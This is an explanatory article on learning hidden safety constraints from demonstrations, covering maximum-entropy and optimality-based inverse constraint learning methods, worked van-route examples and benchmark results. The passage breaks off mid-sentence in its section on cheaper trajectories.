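# Maximum-entropy and optimality-condition methods for learning constraints from demonstrations

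## What does it mean to learn a constraint from demonstrations?

Learning constraints from demonstrations is a problem in robotics and machine learning. A demonstrator, human or machine, performs a task well while obeying some rule. A learning algorithm receives recordings of the performance and a description of the task that omits the rule, and tries to infer the rule from the behaviour. Usually the aim is to have a robot obey the same rule in other tasks. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a kitchen robot, which should not break a plate whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. People seldom think to state such a rule, because a human helper would take it for granted, and it is also hard to express mathematically.

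Constraint learning grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, where an algorithm looks for a reward function that would explain an expert's behaviour. Control engineers call this idea inverse optimal control, and Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to a 1964 paper by Rudolf Kalman. In constraint learning, the learner usually knows what the demonstrator is trying to achieve and looks for what the demonstrator may not do.

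### The task, the demonstration and the unsafe set

A van driver makes the same trip from a depot to a shop every morning. The route over a bridge takes ten minutes, and the ring road takes fourteen. Although the driver is in a hurry, he always takes the ring road because the bridge has a weight limit, which the learner's map doesn't show.

A *state* $s_t$ describes the situation at step $t$, here the van's position. An *action* $a_t$ is what the driver does there, such as turning left, and the *dynamics* $f$ give the state that follows. A *trajectory* $\xi$ is the whole sequence of states and actions. Its *reward* $R(\xi)$ measures how well it serves the demonstrator's purpose, and *cost* is reward with the sign reversed, so the van driver's cost is minutes on the road. A *demonstration* is a recorded trajectory by an agent doing the task while obeying the unknown constraint. In this notation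 the driver solves

$$\max_{\xi}\; R(\xi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t),\quad s_0=s_{\text{start}},\quad s_T=s_{\text{goal}},\quad s_t\notin\mathcal{U}\ \text{for all } t.$$

The *unsafe set* $\mathcal{U}$ contains the states that the constraint forbids, and the *safe set* $\mathcal{S}$ contains all other states. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) sets up the problem in nearly this form, but with a cost to minimise instead of a reward to maximise. The learner must recover $\mathcal{U}$ without any examples of violations, knowing only that every demonstrated trajectory stayed in $\mathcal{S}$.

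Everything in the formula except $\mathcal{U}$ belongs to the *nominal model*, which is the learner's model of the task and its reward before it adds any unknown constraint. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a generic car model that allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A real car may be on a road with a speed limit of 100 km/h and have an engine that can accelerate it at only 4 m/s². The learner would have to discover both limits from the driving. A constraint can rule out a state, an action, or any *feature*, meaning a measurable property of states and actions. A nominal model can also come from earlier observation. Scobee and Sastry estimated a reward from people walking across an empty floor, then used later recordings to detect an obstacle that had appeared there.

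Most of this work takes the reward as given. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that many combinations of reward and constraint would produce the same behaviour, so fixing the reward removes one source of ambiguity. But this is a strong assumption. If the van driver likes the view from the ring road, a learner whose reward counts only travel time will wrongly infer that the bridge is forbidden.

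### Constraints and penalties

A learner could also explain the detour without a rule, by adding a penalty for crossing the bridge. Any penalty above four minutes reproduces the driver's choice. Suppose the learner picks five, and roadworks then stretch the ring road to twenty minutes. The bridge takes ten minutes, or fifteen with the penalty, so a planner using the learned penalty sends an overweight van across it. A constraint would forbid the crossing regardless of travel times.

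Liu and colleagues construct a two-path example with this structure, as does *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Yue and colleagues also tested it in four small grid worlds, where an agent walks to a goal around forbidden cells. They learned a penalty and a constraint in each world, then moved both to a version with a larger reward at the goal (between 2 and 15, up from 1) and twice as much randomness in the agent's movement. Policies trained with the transferred penalties entered forbidden cells, while violations fell to zero for policies trained with the transferred constraints.

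Penalties did, however, take fewer rounds of learning than constraints in the original grid worlds, and Yue and colleagues support this with theory. Ignoring constants, their bound on the samples needed to learn a constraint is $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ times their bound for a penalty, where the discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much future reward counts. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound for a constraint is 100 times as large. A penalty may be good enough for someone who only wants to copy the demonstrator in the same setting.

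Penalties cause a second difficulty during learning. Chou and colleagues argued in 2018 that when avoidance is just another term in the reward, the learner cannot distinguish movements that serve to avoid the penalty from those that improve the trajectory in their own right. This makes it hard to isolate the part that should carry over to tasks with other goals. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations with Grid and Parametric Representations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2019), the extended version of their work, includes a comparison with inverse reinforcement learning in which a constraint learned as a penalty led to unsafe behaviour.

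A *soft constraint* falls between the two, capping average cost but allowing occasional violations. Below, "constraint" alone means a hard constraint.

The main reason to learn a constraint is the hope of reusing it on other tasks. A self-driving car has to keep clear of an accident scene wherever it is heading, and the van has to keep off the bridge whichever shop it serves. But Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) show a limit to this reuse in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*. They consider a driver steering between trees, where the true failure is hitting a tree. A car two metres from a trunk at high speed has not hit it yet but can no longer avoid it. A driver who avoids all collisions must therefore also avoid every state that leads inevitably to one, so safe demonstrations cannot show which of the two rules the driver is following. For an idealised version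 of the learning problem, Qadri and colleagues prove that the learner recovers the larger set, the states from which failure is inevitable. That set depends on the brakes and steering of the car used in the demonstrations, so a constraint learned from a nimble car could be too permissive for a heavy lorry, even among the same trees.

### The shared inference

Methods for learning constraints are based on the inference that if the demonstrator could have done better by going somewhere but did not, something probably forbids it. The van driver, for example, could have saved four minutes by taking the bridge but did not take it. Kim and colleagues describe the learned constraint as one that forbids highly rewarding behaviour the expert could have chosen but did not.

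Let $\xi^*$ be a demonstration from a perfect optimiser. Any trajectory $\xi$ that respects the dynamics, the start and the goal, and earns a reward greater than $R(\xi^*)$, must certainly enter the unsafe set somewhere, since otherwise the demonstrator would have chosen it over $\xi^*$. If the demonstrator makes mistakes, this conclusion is only probable, and how probable depends on how large and how frequent the mistakes are.

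Even in the perfect case, we can infer more about which states are safe than about which are unsafe. Every state a demonstration passes through is safe. If the driver passed up a better route, at least one state along it must be unsafe, but we can't tell which. We learn almost nothing when the driver passes up a worse route, because there was no reason to take it anyway.

### Many constraints fit the same behaviour

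Suppose the bridge route has three stretches that the ring road does not share: an approach street, the bridge and an exit street. Forbidding any one, any two or all three of them explains the detour, which makes seven explanations. Suppose the town also has twenty other roads that the van has never used and that offer no quicker route. Each may be forbidden or allowed without affecting the driver's choice, so each doubles the number of explanations, bringing the total to more than seven million.

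A problem is *ill-posed* when the data do not determine a single answer. Chou and colleagues measured the extent of this ambiguity in a grid of 25 cells with a U-shaped unsafe region, where an agent takes the shortest permitted path between a start and a goal. Any combination of cells could in principle be unsafe, which gives $2^{25}$ candidates, about 33.6 million. If the learner uses demonstrations only to mark the visited cells as safe, one demonstration leaves 262,144 candidates and four leave 256. If the learner also uses the fact that every shorter path must include an unsafe cell, one demonstration leaves 11,648 candidates and four leave 3.

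More demonstrations of the same kind would not distinguish between those last three. They differ on two cells, at least one of which is unsafe, and no choice of start and goal yields a shorter path through only one of them. The limit comes from the cost function, since an agent that minimizes only distance will never take a path that reveals the difference.

A rule that forbids everything the demonstrations did not visit can never contradict the data, but it is nearly useless, because a van that obeyed it could never deliver to a new street. Some learning methods tend towards this rule. Scobee and Sastry point out that if their method may forbid any set of state-action pairs, it will always forbid every pair that was not demonstrated, since removing each alternative makes the demonstrated behaviour more likely. Kim and colleagues describe the same problem when an algorithm compares the expert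 with a partly random policy. Such a policy gives every reachable state some probability, so the comparison penalises each state that the expert skipped.

The remedies all use something from outside the demonstrations. Scobee and Sastry build the constraint one state, action or feature at a time, and stop when adding another would explain little more. Others fix a *constraint parameterisation*, an assumed shape such as a box with unknown edges, so the learner has only a few numbers to find. Kim and colleagues use demonstrations of several tasks that share a constraint, because a state that is out of the way for one task may lie on the direct route for another. That helps in practice, but their condition for identifying a constraint exactly is severe. It requires as many distinct optimal policies as there are state-action pairs, each at the limit of what the constraint allows.

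### Two ways to deal with the ambiguity

Methods differ in what they do with the candidates that remain. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) sorts them into *inverse constrained reinforcement learning* (ICRL) and constrained inverse optimal control. ICRL methods alternate between training a policy under the current estimate of the constraint and updating that estimate. They can handle unknown dynamics but usually need a great deal of trial and error. Inverse optimal control methods work directly from the optimality of the demonstrations and need less data, but they typically require known dynamics and a known form of constraint. The two groups also tend to model the demonstrator differently. Most ICRL methods use the maximum-entropy model described next, although Kim and colleagues' method builds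 on a different framework.

The maximum-entropy approach ranks candidate constraints by how probable they make the recorded demonstrations. It assumes that the demonstrator is noisily optimal, so better trajectories are more probable but worse ones remain possible. If the bridge were open, a hurried driver would seldom choose the ring road, so a month of mornings on it would be very unlikely. Closing the bridge makes those mornings much more probable. Closing a remote lane barely changes their probability, because the driver would hardly ever have used it, so the lane ranks low. The approach street and the bridge tie if only one attractive route uses them. If a sixteen-minute route through the back streets also crosses the bridge, closing the bridge removes both alternatives to the ring road, so the bridge ranks higher.

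The optimality-based approach keeps every constraint in the assumed class under which the demonstrations are optimal. It classes a state as safe if all these constraints allow it, unsafe if they all forbid it, and undecided otherwise. This gives a *conservative estimate*, meaning that if the assumptions hold, every state classed as safe or unsafe is classed correctly. After the driver's first route, each of the three stretches is undecided. If later deliveries take the van along the approach street and the exit street, the bridge is the only stretch left that could be forbidden. The 2018 method relied on *global optimality*, where no permitted trajectory anywhere is better, and generated lower-cost trajectories as evidence of what must be unsafe. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, relaxed this to *local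 optimality*, where no permitted trajectory close by is better. They tested candidate constraints against the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, a standard set of equations and inequalities for constrained optimisation.

The maximum-entropy approach began partly as a reply to the optimality-based one. In 2018, Chou and colleagues allowed users to supply an "energy" function that scores each possible unsafe set, and their program would return the best-scoring set consistent with the data. In their experiments, the function favoured smooth shapes by penalising cells that differed from their neighbours. Scobee and Sastry (preprint September 2019, ICLR 2020) objected that the method gave no way to choose the scoring function. They proposed the probability of the demonstrations as a principled score.

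The objection was a fair criticism of the 2018 method's scoring function. It did not apply to the method's other output, the set of cells that every consistent solution marks as unsafe, which needs no score. Scobee and Sastry's ranking has its own assumptions. It treats all candidate constraints as equally likely before any demonstrations are seen, and it depends on a particular model of the demonstrator's mistakes.

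Keeping every candidate also has a practical drawback, because a robot arm in a cluttered home may find no path through the states it can guarantee to be safe. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) addresses this within the optimality-based approach by placing a probability distribution over the surviving constraints. The robot can then weigh risk against efficiency and update the distribution as it moves. The update gives equal likelihood to every constraint under which the demonstrations are locally optimal and zero to the rest. The demonstrations therefore eliminate some candidates but don't rank the others, so any initial preference among those must come from the user's prior.

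## How does the maximum-entropy approach find constraints?

The maximum-entropy approach ranks constraints by how probable they make the demonstrations, which requires a formula for how likely a demonstrator is to take each possible trajectory. Brian Ziebart and colleagues brought the formula into inverse reinforcement learning in 2008 to recover rewards, and Scobee and Sastry adapted it to constraints.

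### From noisy choices to a likelihood

Under the maximum-entropy model, a demonstrator who obeys a constraint $C$ takes a permitted trajectory $\xi$ with probability

$$P(\xi\mid C)=\frac{e^{\beta R(\xi)}}{Z(C)},\qquad Z(C)=\sum_{\xi'\ \text{permitted by}\ C} e^{\beta R(\xi')},$$

and never takes a forbidden one. The *rationality parameter* $\beta$ sets how strongly the demonstrator prefers higher reward. At $\beta=0$ every permitted trajectory is equally probable, and as $\beta$ grows the demonstrator approaches a perfect optimiser. The *partition function* $Z(C)$ adds up the exponentiated rewards of all permitted trajectories, so that dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one.

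The name comes from entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. Among the many distributions over trajectories with the same average reward, the exponential one has the highest entropy, so using it assumes no preference other than for higher reward.

Suppose a 22-minute country lane gives the van driver a fourth route to the shop, besides the direct route, the ring road and the back streets. Let the reward be minus the number of minutes and let $\beta$ be 0.5, so that each extra minute makes a route about 39% less probable. The model then gives these probabilities:

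| Route | Minutes | Nothing closed | Approach street closed | Bridge closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, over the bridge | 10 | 84.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Ring road | 14 | 11.4% | 72.1% | 98.2% |
| Back streets, over the bridge | 16 | 4.2% | 26.5% | 0% |
| Country lane | 22 | 0.2% | 1.3% | 1.8% |

The driver takes the ring road on 20 mornings in a row. If nothing is closed, the probability of that is about $10^{-19}$. It rises to 0.15% if the approach street is closed and to 70% if the bridge is closed, so a closed bridge is a much better explanation than a closed approach street.

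In general, the probability of $N$ independent demonstrations $\xi_1,\dots,\xi_N$ is the product of their separate probabilities:

$$P(\mathcal{D}\mid C)=\frac{1}{Z(C)^N}\prod_{i=1}^{N}e^{\beta R(\xi_i)}\quad\text{if } C \text{ permits every } \xi_i,\ \text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The rewards of the demonstrations are fixed, so the product on the right does not depend on the constraint. The learner can raise the likelihood only by reducing $Z(C)$, and it cannot forbid any demonstration, because that would make the likelihood zero.

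Forbidding a trajectory takes its term out of the sum $Z$. Let $p$ be the total probability that the unconstrained model gave to all the trajectories that $C$ forbids. Then

$$Z(C)=(1-p)\,Z(\varnothing),$$

where $Z(\varnothing)$ is the partition function with nothing forbidden. The best constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability mass while leaving every demonstration intact. Closing the bridge removes 88.4% of the mass and closing the approach street removes 84.2%.

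### Why the learner needs a restricted list of candidates

Taken literally, this rule would also close the country lane, because the driver never used it and closing it raises the probability of the 20 mornings from 70% to 100%. In the same way, an unrestricted search would forbid everything that nobody demonstrated.

Scobee and Sastry considered three ways to prevent this. A designer who knows the system could write a library of plausible constraints and restrict the learner to it. Or the learner could consider every combination of simple constraints and penalize larger combinations. This discourages overfitting, but the number of combinations doubles with each additional state, action or feature.

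They chose a third way, building the constraint step by step from *minimal constraints*. Each forbids a single state, a single action wherever it occurs, or a single feature wherever it appears. Adding the best one at each step may miss the best combination, but a known bound limits how far the result can fall short.

The method scores candidate states, actions and features by the probability mass that forbidding each would remove, so it favours broad candidates. If the learner's map labels all bridges with a "bridge" feature, forbidding that feature removes at least as much mass as forbidding the one bridge on the van's route. The learner would then forbid every bridge in town unless a demonstration crossed one. This generalisation is useful if the driver avoids all bridges, but it is a serious mistake if only one bridge is weak.

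### The greedy algorithm

To score a candidate, the learner needs the probability that a trajectory touches it at least once. Even a small grid has too many trajectories to list, so the algorithm computes this probability one time step at a time.

A backward pass computes how the modelled demonstrator behaves. For deterministic dynamics $f$, a time limit $T$ and no discounting, it calculates

$$V_t(s)=\ln\sum_a e^{\beta R(s,a)+V_{t+1}(f(s,a))},\qquad \pi_t(a\mid s)=e^{\beta R(s,a)+V_{t+1}(f(s,a))-V_t(s)}.$$

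Here $e^{V_t(s)}$ is the combined weight of all the ways to finish the task from state $s$, and $\pi_t(a\mid s)$ is the share of that weight from those that begin with action $a$. At the start state, $V_0$ is $\ln Z$.

A forward pass then calculates how probability spreads from the start. Ziebart and colleagues' original version counts the expected number of visits to each state, so a van that went round a roundabout three times would be counted three times. Scobee and Sastry needed the proportion of trajectories that touch each candidate at least once. For each state and time, their version tracks the probability of being there and how much of that probability comes from trajectories that have already touched each candidate. When an action touches a candidate, the algorithm adds to that candidate's total only the probability from trajectories that had not touched it before. The total at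 the time limit is the candidate's $p$.

The full procedure is a loop:

1. Start with no learned constraints.
2. Run both passes under the current constraints to find $p$ for every candidate.
3. Discard every candidate that any demonstration touches, and pick the one with the largest $p$ from the rest.
4. Calculate how much closer the model's predictions would come to the demonstrations if this candidate were forbidden. Stop if the improvement does not exceed a threshold.
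5. Otherwise forbid it and return to step 2.

Forbidding a state removes every action available there, so a trajectory that reaches it has no allowed action. The learner therefore also forbids any action that is certain to lead to such a state, and repeats this until there are no more actions to forbid. For example, if every exit from a side street is forbidden, the turn into it becomes forbidden too. This process finds states from which a violation is inevitable. Qadri and colleagues showed that these states are indistinguishable from true failures in safe demonstrations.

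### What the stopping threshold means

Step 4 measures the mismatch with the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they differ more. Scobee and Sastry compare $P_\mathcal{D}$, the observed frequencies of the demonstrated trajectories, with the model's probabilities. They preferred the KL divergence to the likelihood because the likelihood of a set of demonstrations shrinks as the set grows, even if each demonstration is as probable as before.

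For deterministic dynamics and demonstrations without violations, the improvement has a simple form. Substituting the maximum-entropy formula into the definition of the divergence gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_\mathcal{D}\,\|\,P_C)=\sum_{\xi}P_\mathcal{D}(\xi)\ln\frac{P_\mathcal{D}(\xi)}{P(\xi\mid C)}=K+\ln Z(C),$$

where $K$ depends on the demonstrations and their rewards but not on the constraint. Adding a candidate that removes a fraction $p$ of the *current* probability mass multiplies $Z$ by $1-p$. The divergence therefore falls by

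$$\Delta=-\ln(1-p).$$

The observed frequencies and the number of demonstrations have cancelled out. Scobee and Sastry used a threshold of 0.1 in their main experiments, which corresponds to $p=1-e^{-0.1}$, or about 9.5%. Their algorithm thus amounts to repeatedly finding the undemonstrated candidate touched by the largest expected share of trajectories under the model, and forbidding it if that share is above 9.5%.

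In the van example, closing the bridge lowers the divergence by 2.15, well above the threshold. The lane then carries 1.8% of the remaining probability, and closing it would lower the divergence by only 0.018, so the learner stops and leaves the lane open. This result depends on the assumed $\beta$. With $\beta=0.1$, the modelled driver cares much less about time and would take the lane on 31% of mornings once the bridge is closed. Closing the lane would then lower the divergence by 0.37, so the learner would wrongly close it too.

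The algorithm uses demonstrations only to rule out candidate constraints. It rules out a candidate if even one demonstration touches it, and further touches make no difference, so two sets of demonstrations that touch the same candidates always produce the same constraints. If the model predicts that half of all trajectories pass through a state, but only one demonstration in a thousand does, the algorithm still treats the state as permitted. A single violation in the data can therefore prevent the algorithm from finding a real constraint.

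More demonstrations help because they bring more vetoes. Consider a harmless feature that 10% of the demonstrator's trajectories would touch. The probability that none of $N$ independent demonstrations touches it is

$$(1-p)^N=0.9^N,$$

which is about 35% for 10 demonstrations and 0.003% for 100. If the learner has already found the real constraints, so that its model agrees with the demonstrator about that 10%, a feature that escapes will just pass the 9.5% threshold and become a false constraint. A map has many such candidates, so with 10 demonstrations the learner should expect to forbid some of them.

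A fixed threshold therefore requires different amounts of evidence depending on the number of demonstrations. Forbidding a candidate multiplies the likelihood of all $N$ demonstrations by $e^{N\Delta}$. At the threshold of 0.1, this factor is only 2.7 for 10 demonstrations but about 22,000 for 100. The threshold can also exclude well-supported constraints. If 5% of trajectories would visit a state under the model, the chance that 100 demonstrations all avoid it by accident is about 0.6%. This is fairly good evidence of a constraint, but the algorithm does not add it because 5% is below 9.5%. A threshold that fell as the number of demonstrations rose would use the data better.

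Unlimited demonstrations would rule out every candidate constraint that forbids a state a safe trajectory can reach. A noisily optimal demonstrator gives some probability to every permitted trajectory, and so would eventually visit all such states. This is why Qadri and colleagues could prove their result for a single round of learning. Their idealised learner compares a noisy demonstrator who obeys the constraint with an unconstrained noisy policy, and failure must be inevitable from any state that only the unconstrained policy visits.

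### Tests on a grid and on people

Scobee and Sastry first tested the algorithm on a 9-by-9 grid. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner and has to reach the bottom-right, moving one cell at a time in any of eight directions. Its reward is the negative of the distance travelled. Some cells have a green or blue feature. The true environment forbade certain features, actions and cells, and the learner received 100 demonstrations drawn from the maximum-entropy model of that environment.

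The learner identified six constraints, first on a feature, then on an action, then on four cells, and all six were correct. It missed others, including a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, which takes the agent away from its goal. The model already gave that move a very low probability, so its absence from the demonstrations was little evidence of a ban. Such omissions matter little for the same task but could matter for another in which the agent has good reason to move that way.

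They then varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, averaging over ten independent draws for each setting. The share of selected constraints that were false rose as they lowered the threshold and fell as they added demonstrations. Both trends follow from the veto argument, since a lower threshold admits candidates that demonstrations could easily miss by chance, and more demonstrations rule out more of the harmless candidates. With fewer than 10 demonstrations and a very low threshold, the learner matched the data closely but forbade many things that were allowed, so a good fit to the demonstrations doesn't guarantee that the constraints are right.

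The grid test is limited because its demonstrations came from the same formula that the learner assumed. In the second experiment, sixteen volunteers walked across a floor around an obstacle, and Scobee and Sastry mapped their paths onto a grid of one-foot squares. They used a reward they had already estimated from walks across the empty floor, and they allowed only grid cells as candidate constraints.

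The algorithm found the obstacle in the middle of the floor. It forbade only some of the obstacle's cells, but these were enough to make the others unlikely to be visited. It also forbade three cells where there was no obstacle. A lower threshold would have forbidden more of the obstacle's cells, but might also have forbidden more cells outside it.

Chance may explain some of the three false cells. If the 16 volunteers had each contributed one independent walk, there would have been about a 19% chance that none of them crossed a harmless cell with a mass of 10%. But the false cells also made the model fit the volunteers' walks better than the true obstacle did, by shifting the predicted paths to the left of the obstacle. This suggests that the volunteers had some preference that the reward left out, and that the method wrongly represented it as a constraint.

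### Replacing the list of constraints with a neural network

A list of states works for a grid but not for a robot whose joint angles and speeds vary continuously. The original algorithm also requires the dynamics in advance. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) removed both limitations by training a neural network to recognise permitted behaviour. This requires no formula for the dynamics, but the learner must be able to practise in a simulator.

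The network is a classifier $\zeta_\theta(s,a)$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$. It outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each state and action, where 1 means permitted and 0 forbidden. A trajectory's score $\zeta_\theta(\xi)$ is the product of the scores of all its steps, and it replaces the yes-or-no test of whether the trajectory is permitted. The average log-likelihood of the demonstrations becomes

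$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[\beta R(\xi_i)+\ln\zeta_\theta(\xi_i)\bigr]-\ln\int e^{\beta R(\xi)}\zeta_\theta(\xi)\,d\xi.$$

The integral is the partition function again, now over a continuous space. Nobody can calculate it directly, but training only needs to know how the likelihood changes with $\theta$. Differentiating the last term produces a weighted average, in which the weight of each trajectory is its probability under the current classifier:

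$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_\theta\ln\zeta_\theta(\xi_i)\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\pi_\theta}\bigl[\nabla_\theta\ln\zeta_\theta(\xi)\bigr].$$

The first term is an average over the expert's trajectories, and the second is an average over those of $\pi_\theta$, the maximum-entropy policy that obeys the current estimate of the constraint. Following the gradient raises the classifier's scores where the expert goes and lowers them where the policy goes. Where both go equally often, the two effects cancel. Training therefore depends on how often the expert goes somewhere, whereas the greedy algorithm used demonstrations only to rule out candidate constraints that they violated.

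To estimate the second average, the learner needs a policy to sample from. An inner loop trains one by constrained reinforcement learning, solving

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ J(\pi)+\frac{1}{\beta}\mathcal{H}(\pi)-\lambda\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\pi}[1-\zeta_\theta(\xi)]-\alpha\bigr).$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected reward and $\mathcal{H}(\pi)$ is its entropy. The multiplier $\lambda$ penalizes violations and rises as long as they exceed the budget $\alpha$. A hard constraint calls for a budget of zero, but no policy could meet that budget because the network never outputs exactly 1. Anwar and colleagues therefore describe using a very small positive budget.

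Training a new policy after every small change to the classifier would be slow. The learner instead reuses trajectories from an older policy, multiplying each step by an *importance weight*, the ratio of the new classifier's score to the old one's:

$$\omega(s,a)=\frac{\zeta_\theta(s,a)}{\zeta_{\bar\theta}(s,a)},$$

where $\bar\theta$ are the older parameters. If the score of a step has dropped from 0.8 to 0.4, for instance, the step counts half as much, because the new policy would take it less often. The ratio is this simple because both policies have the same reward term, which cancels. The approximation becomes unreliable once the two policies differ a great deal, so the learner stops reusing old trajectories when bounds on the KL divergence between the policies get too large.

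The network faces the same temptation as the greedy algorithm to forbid whatever the expert did not do. Anwar and colleagues counter it with a *regulariser*, an extra term in the objective:

$$-\delta\sum_{\xi}\bigl|1-\zeta_\theta(\xi)\bigr|.$$

The sum runs over both the expert's trajectories and the policy's. A larger $\delta$ pushes more scores towards 1. $\delta$ serves the same purpose as the stopping threshold in the greedy algorithm, and someone must also choose its value. They set it to 0.5 or 0.6, depending on the task.

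The gradient requires samples from a noisy policy, which the entropy term $\mathcal{H}(\pi)/\beta$ is meant to produce, but Anwar and colleagues set the weight of that term to zero for every task in their experiments. This corresponds to infinite $\beta$, or a perfect optimiser, although a policy in training still keeps some randomness. The learner then mostly samples the best route it can currently find, lowers its score for the parts that the expert avoids, and looks for the next best route. In practice this is close to the optimality-based approach, which also looks for trajectories that outperform the demonstration.

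### How well does the neural version work?

Anwar and colleagues tested their method on three tasks. In the first, an agent is supposed to drive clockwise round a track on an 11-by-11 grid, and it earns 3 points each time it enters a tile marked with a dollar. An agent trained only on this reward learns to keep stepping on and off one of these tiles, which earns more than doing laps. The learner received one 200-step demonstration by an agent that did laps.

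The other two tasks used simulated robots, a two-legged "half-cheetah" described by 18 numbers and a four-legged "ant" described by 113. Both earned reward for distance covered in any direction. Moving backwards was easier for both, so the experimenters forbade every position more than 3 units behind the start. The learner received 10 demonstrations of 1,000 steps for the half-cheetah and 45 of 500 steps for the ant.

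The learned policies reached expert-level performance on all three tasks, as did a competing method adapted from generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). GAIL trains a network to distinguish the expert's behavior from the learner's, and rewards the learner for behavior that the network classifies as the expert's. The adapted version added the logarithm of the network's score to the known reward as a penalty. A plain classifier trained to separate expert trajectories from others did much worse.

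The differences became clearer when the constraints learned from the ant were used to train two new agents, an ant with two disabled legs and a simple point robot rewarded for moving in a circle of radius 10. Only agents trained with the constraint from the maximum-entropy method matched the experts. Those trained with either alternative never broke the rule, but they got less reward than agents trained without a constraint, which did break it, apparently because both alternatives forbade too much.

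This is good evidence that a learned constraint can transfer, with two reservations. For the point robot, Anwar and colleagues retrained the classifier on the ant's position alone, since the two robots have little else in common. This supplied a large part of what the method had to learn, which is that the rule concerns position. They also did not test the method without its regulariser, although they showed on the half-cheetah that the importance weights and early stopping both matter. It is therefore hard to say how much of the advantage in transfer comes from the maximum-entropy likelihood and how much from the regulariser, which favours fewer constraints.

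A later comparison was less favourable. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a common set of tests and ran their own versions of all three methods. They used five simulated robots, and a car driving in highway traffic replayed from recordings of human drivers. The table gives the share of 100 test runs in which the learned policy broke the hidden limit:

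| Task | Hidden limit | Maximum entropy | GAIL-style penalty | Plain classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | position ≥ −3 | 40% | 0% | 47% |
| Ant | position ≥ −3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pendulum | position ≥ −0.015 | 73% | 100% | 58% |
| Walker | position ≥ −3 | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| Swimmer | position ≤ 0.5 | 88% | 42% | 84% |
| Highway, speed | ≤ 40 m/s | 31% | 14% | 33% |
| Highway, distance | ≥ 20 m | 41% | 19% | 33% |

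The maximum-entropy method broke the limit in at least 19% of runs on every task except the ant. A policy can also have a low violation rate because it does very little. On the walker, the two alternatives never broke the limit but collected average rewards of only 28 and 49, against 127 for the maximum-entropy method. Inactivity does not explain the half-cheetah result, where the GAIL-style method had no violations and earned a higher reward, about 3,480 against 3,020.

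The half-cheetah result is surprising because the robot and the limit are the same as in the 2021 experiments. Part of the difference may come from how violations were counted. Anwar and colleagues counted them per time step, so a policy that briefly exceeded the limit in many runs would have looked nearly perfect, while the benchmark counts each of those runs as a failure. The benchmark also used its own demonstrations. In the same paper, Liu and colleagues proposed a Bayesian variant that learns a distribution over constraints. It had fewer violations than the maximum-entropy method on six of the seven tasks, though it still broke the limit in 59% of runs on the swimmer.

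### ICRL by 2025 and 2026

The 2025 survey by Liu and colleagues describes later versions of the method that relax its original assumptions. Some handle random dynamics, using a related quantity called causal entropy. Others handle small sets of demonstrations, unknown rewards or several interacting agents, and some learn offline, from recordings alone.

Other work has changed what the learner produces. *ILCL* (2025) learns rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. Such rules can require one event to happen before another, which a classifier that scores each step separately cannot express. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses Kim and colleagues' multi-task method, which trains a classifier and a policy against each other, to learn a function that a controller can use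 to keep a system within safe states.

One weakness of the neural version is that the expert and the learner's policy visit many of the same safe states, so the gradient pushes the scores of those states up and down at once. According to Liu and colleagues' survey, this slows training and can lead the classifier to mark safe states as forbidden. The survey describes a 2024 remedy by Peng and Billard, who first select the states that are reliably infeasible and then train the classifier on those states and the demonstrations.

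The other weakness is that the method multiplies the scores of all the steps in a trajectory. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) argue in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* that this is too strict, because one doubtful step can give an otherwise safe trajectory a low score. Long trajectories make this worse. A half-cheetah run has 1,000 steps, so if the classifier scores each step 0.99, the whole run scores about 0.00004. The policy also gets no credit for returning to safety after a doubtful step.

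Papadopoulos and Vouros instead score individual actions by the reward and safety that the learner can expect afterwards. In a state unlike any in the demonstrations, their method discourages the learner from valuing an action more highly than the expert's action in the most similar demonstrated state. An action that leads back to familiar states can still score well, so the learner can recover from a doubtful step. The method produces a policy for the demonstrated task but does not try to reconstruct the constraint, so it gives a robot no explicit rule to apply to a different task.

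## How do cheaper trajectories reveal unsafe states?

A maximum-entropy learner treats a shortcut that the demonstrator did not take as evidence of a constraint. If the demonstrator always finds the best permitted trajectory, the unused shortcut is proof of a constraint. Chou and colleagues' 2018 method relies on this stronger inference. A sampler generates trajectories with a lower cost than the demonstration, and an optimisation program then finds which states could have made all of them unsafe.

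### The set of cheaper trajectories

The learner knows the cost $c$, the dynamics $f$, the set $\mathcal{A}$ of actions the agent can take, and the start and goal. For a globally optimal demonstration $\xi^*$, these define the set

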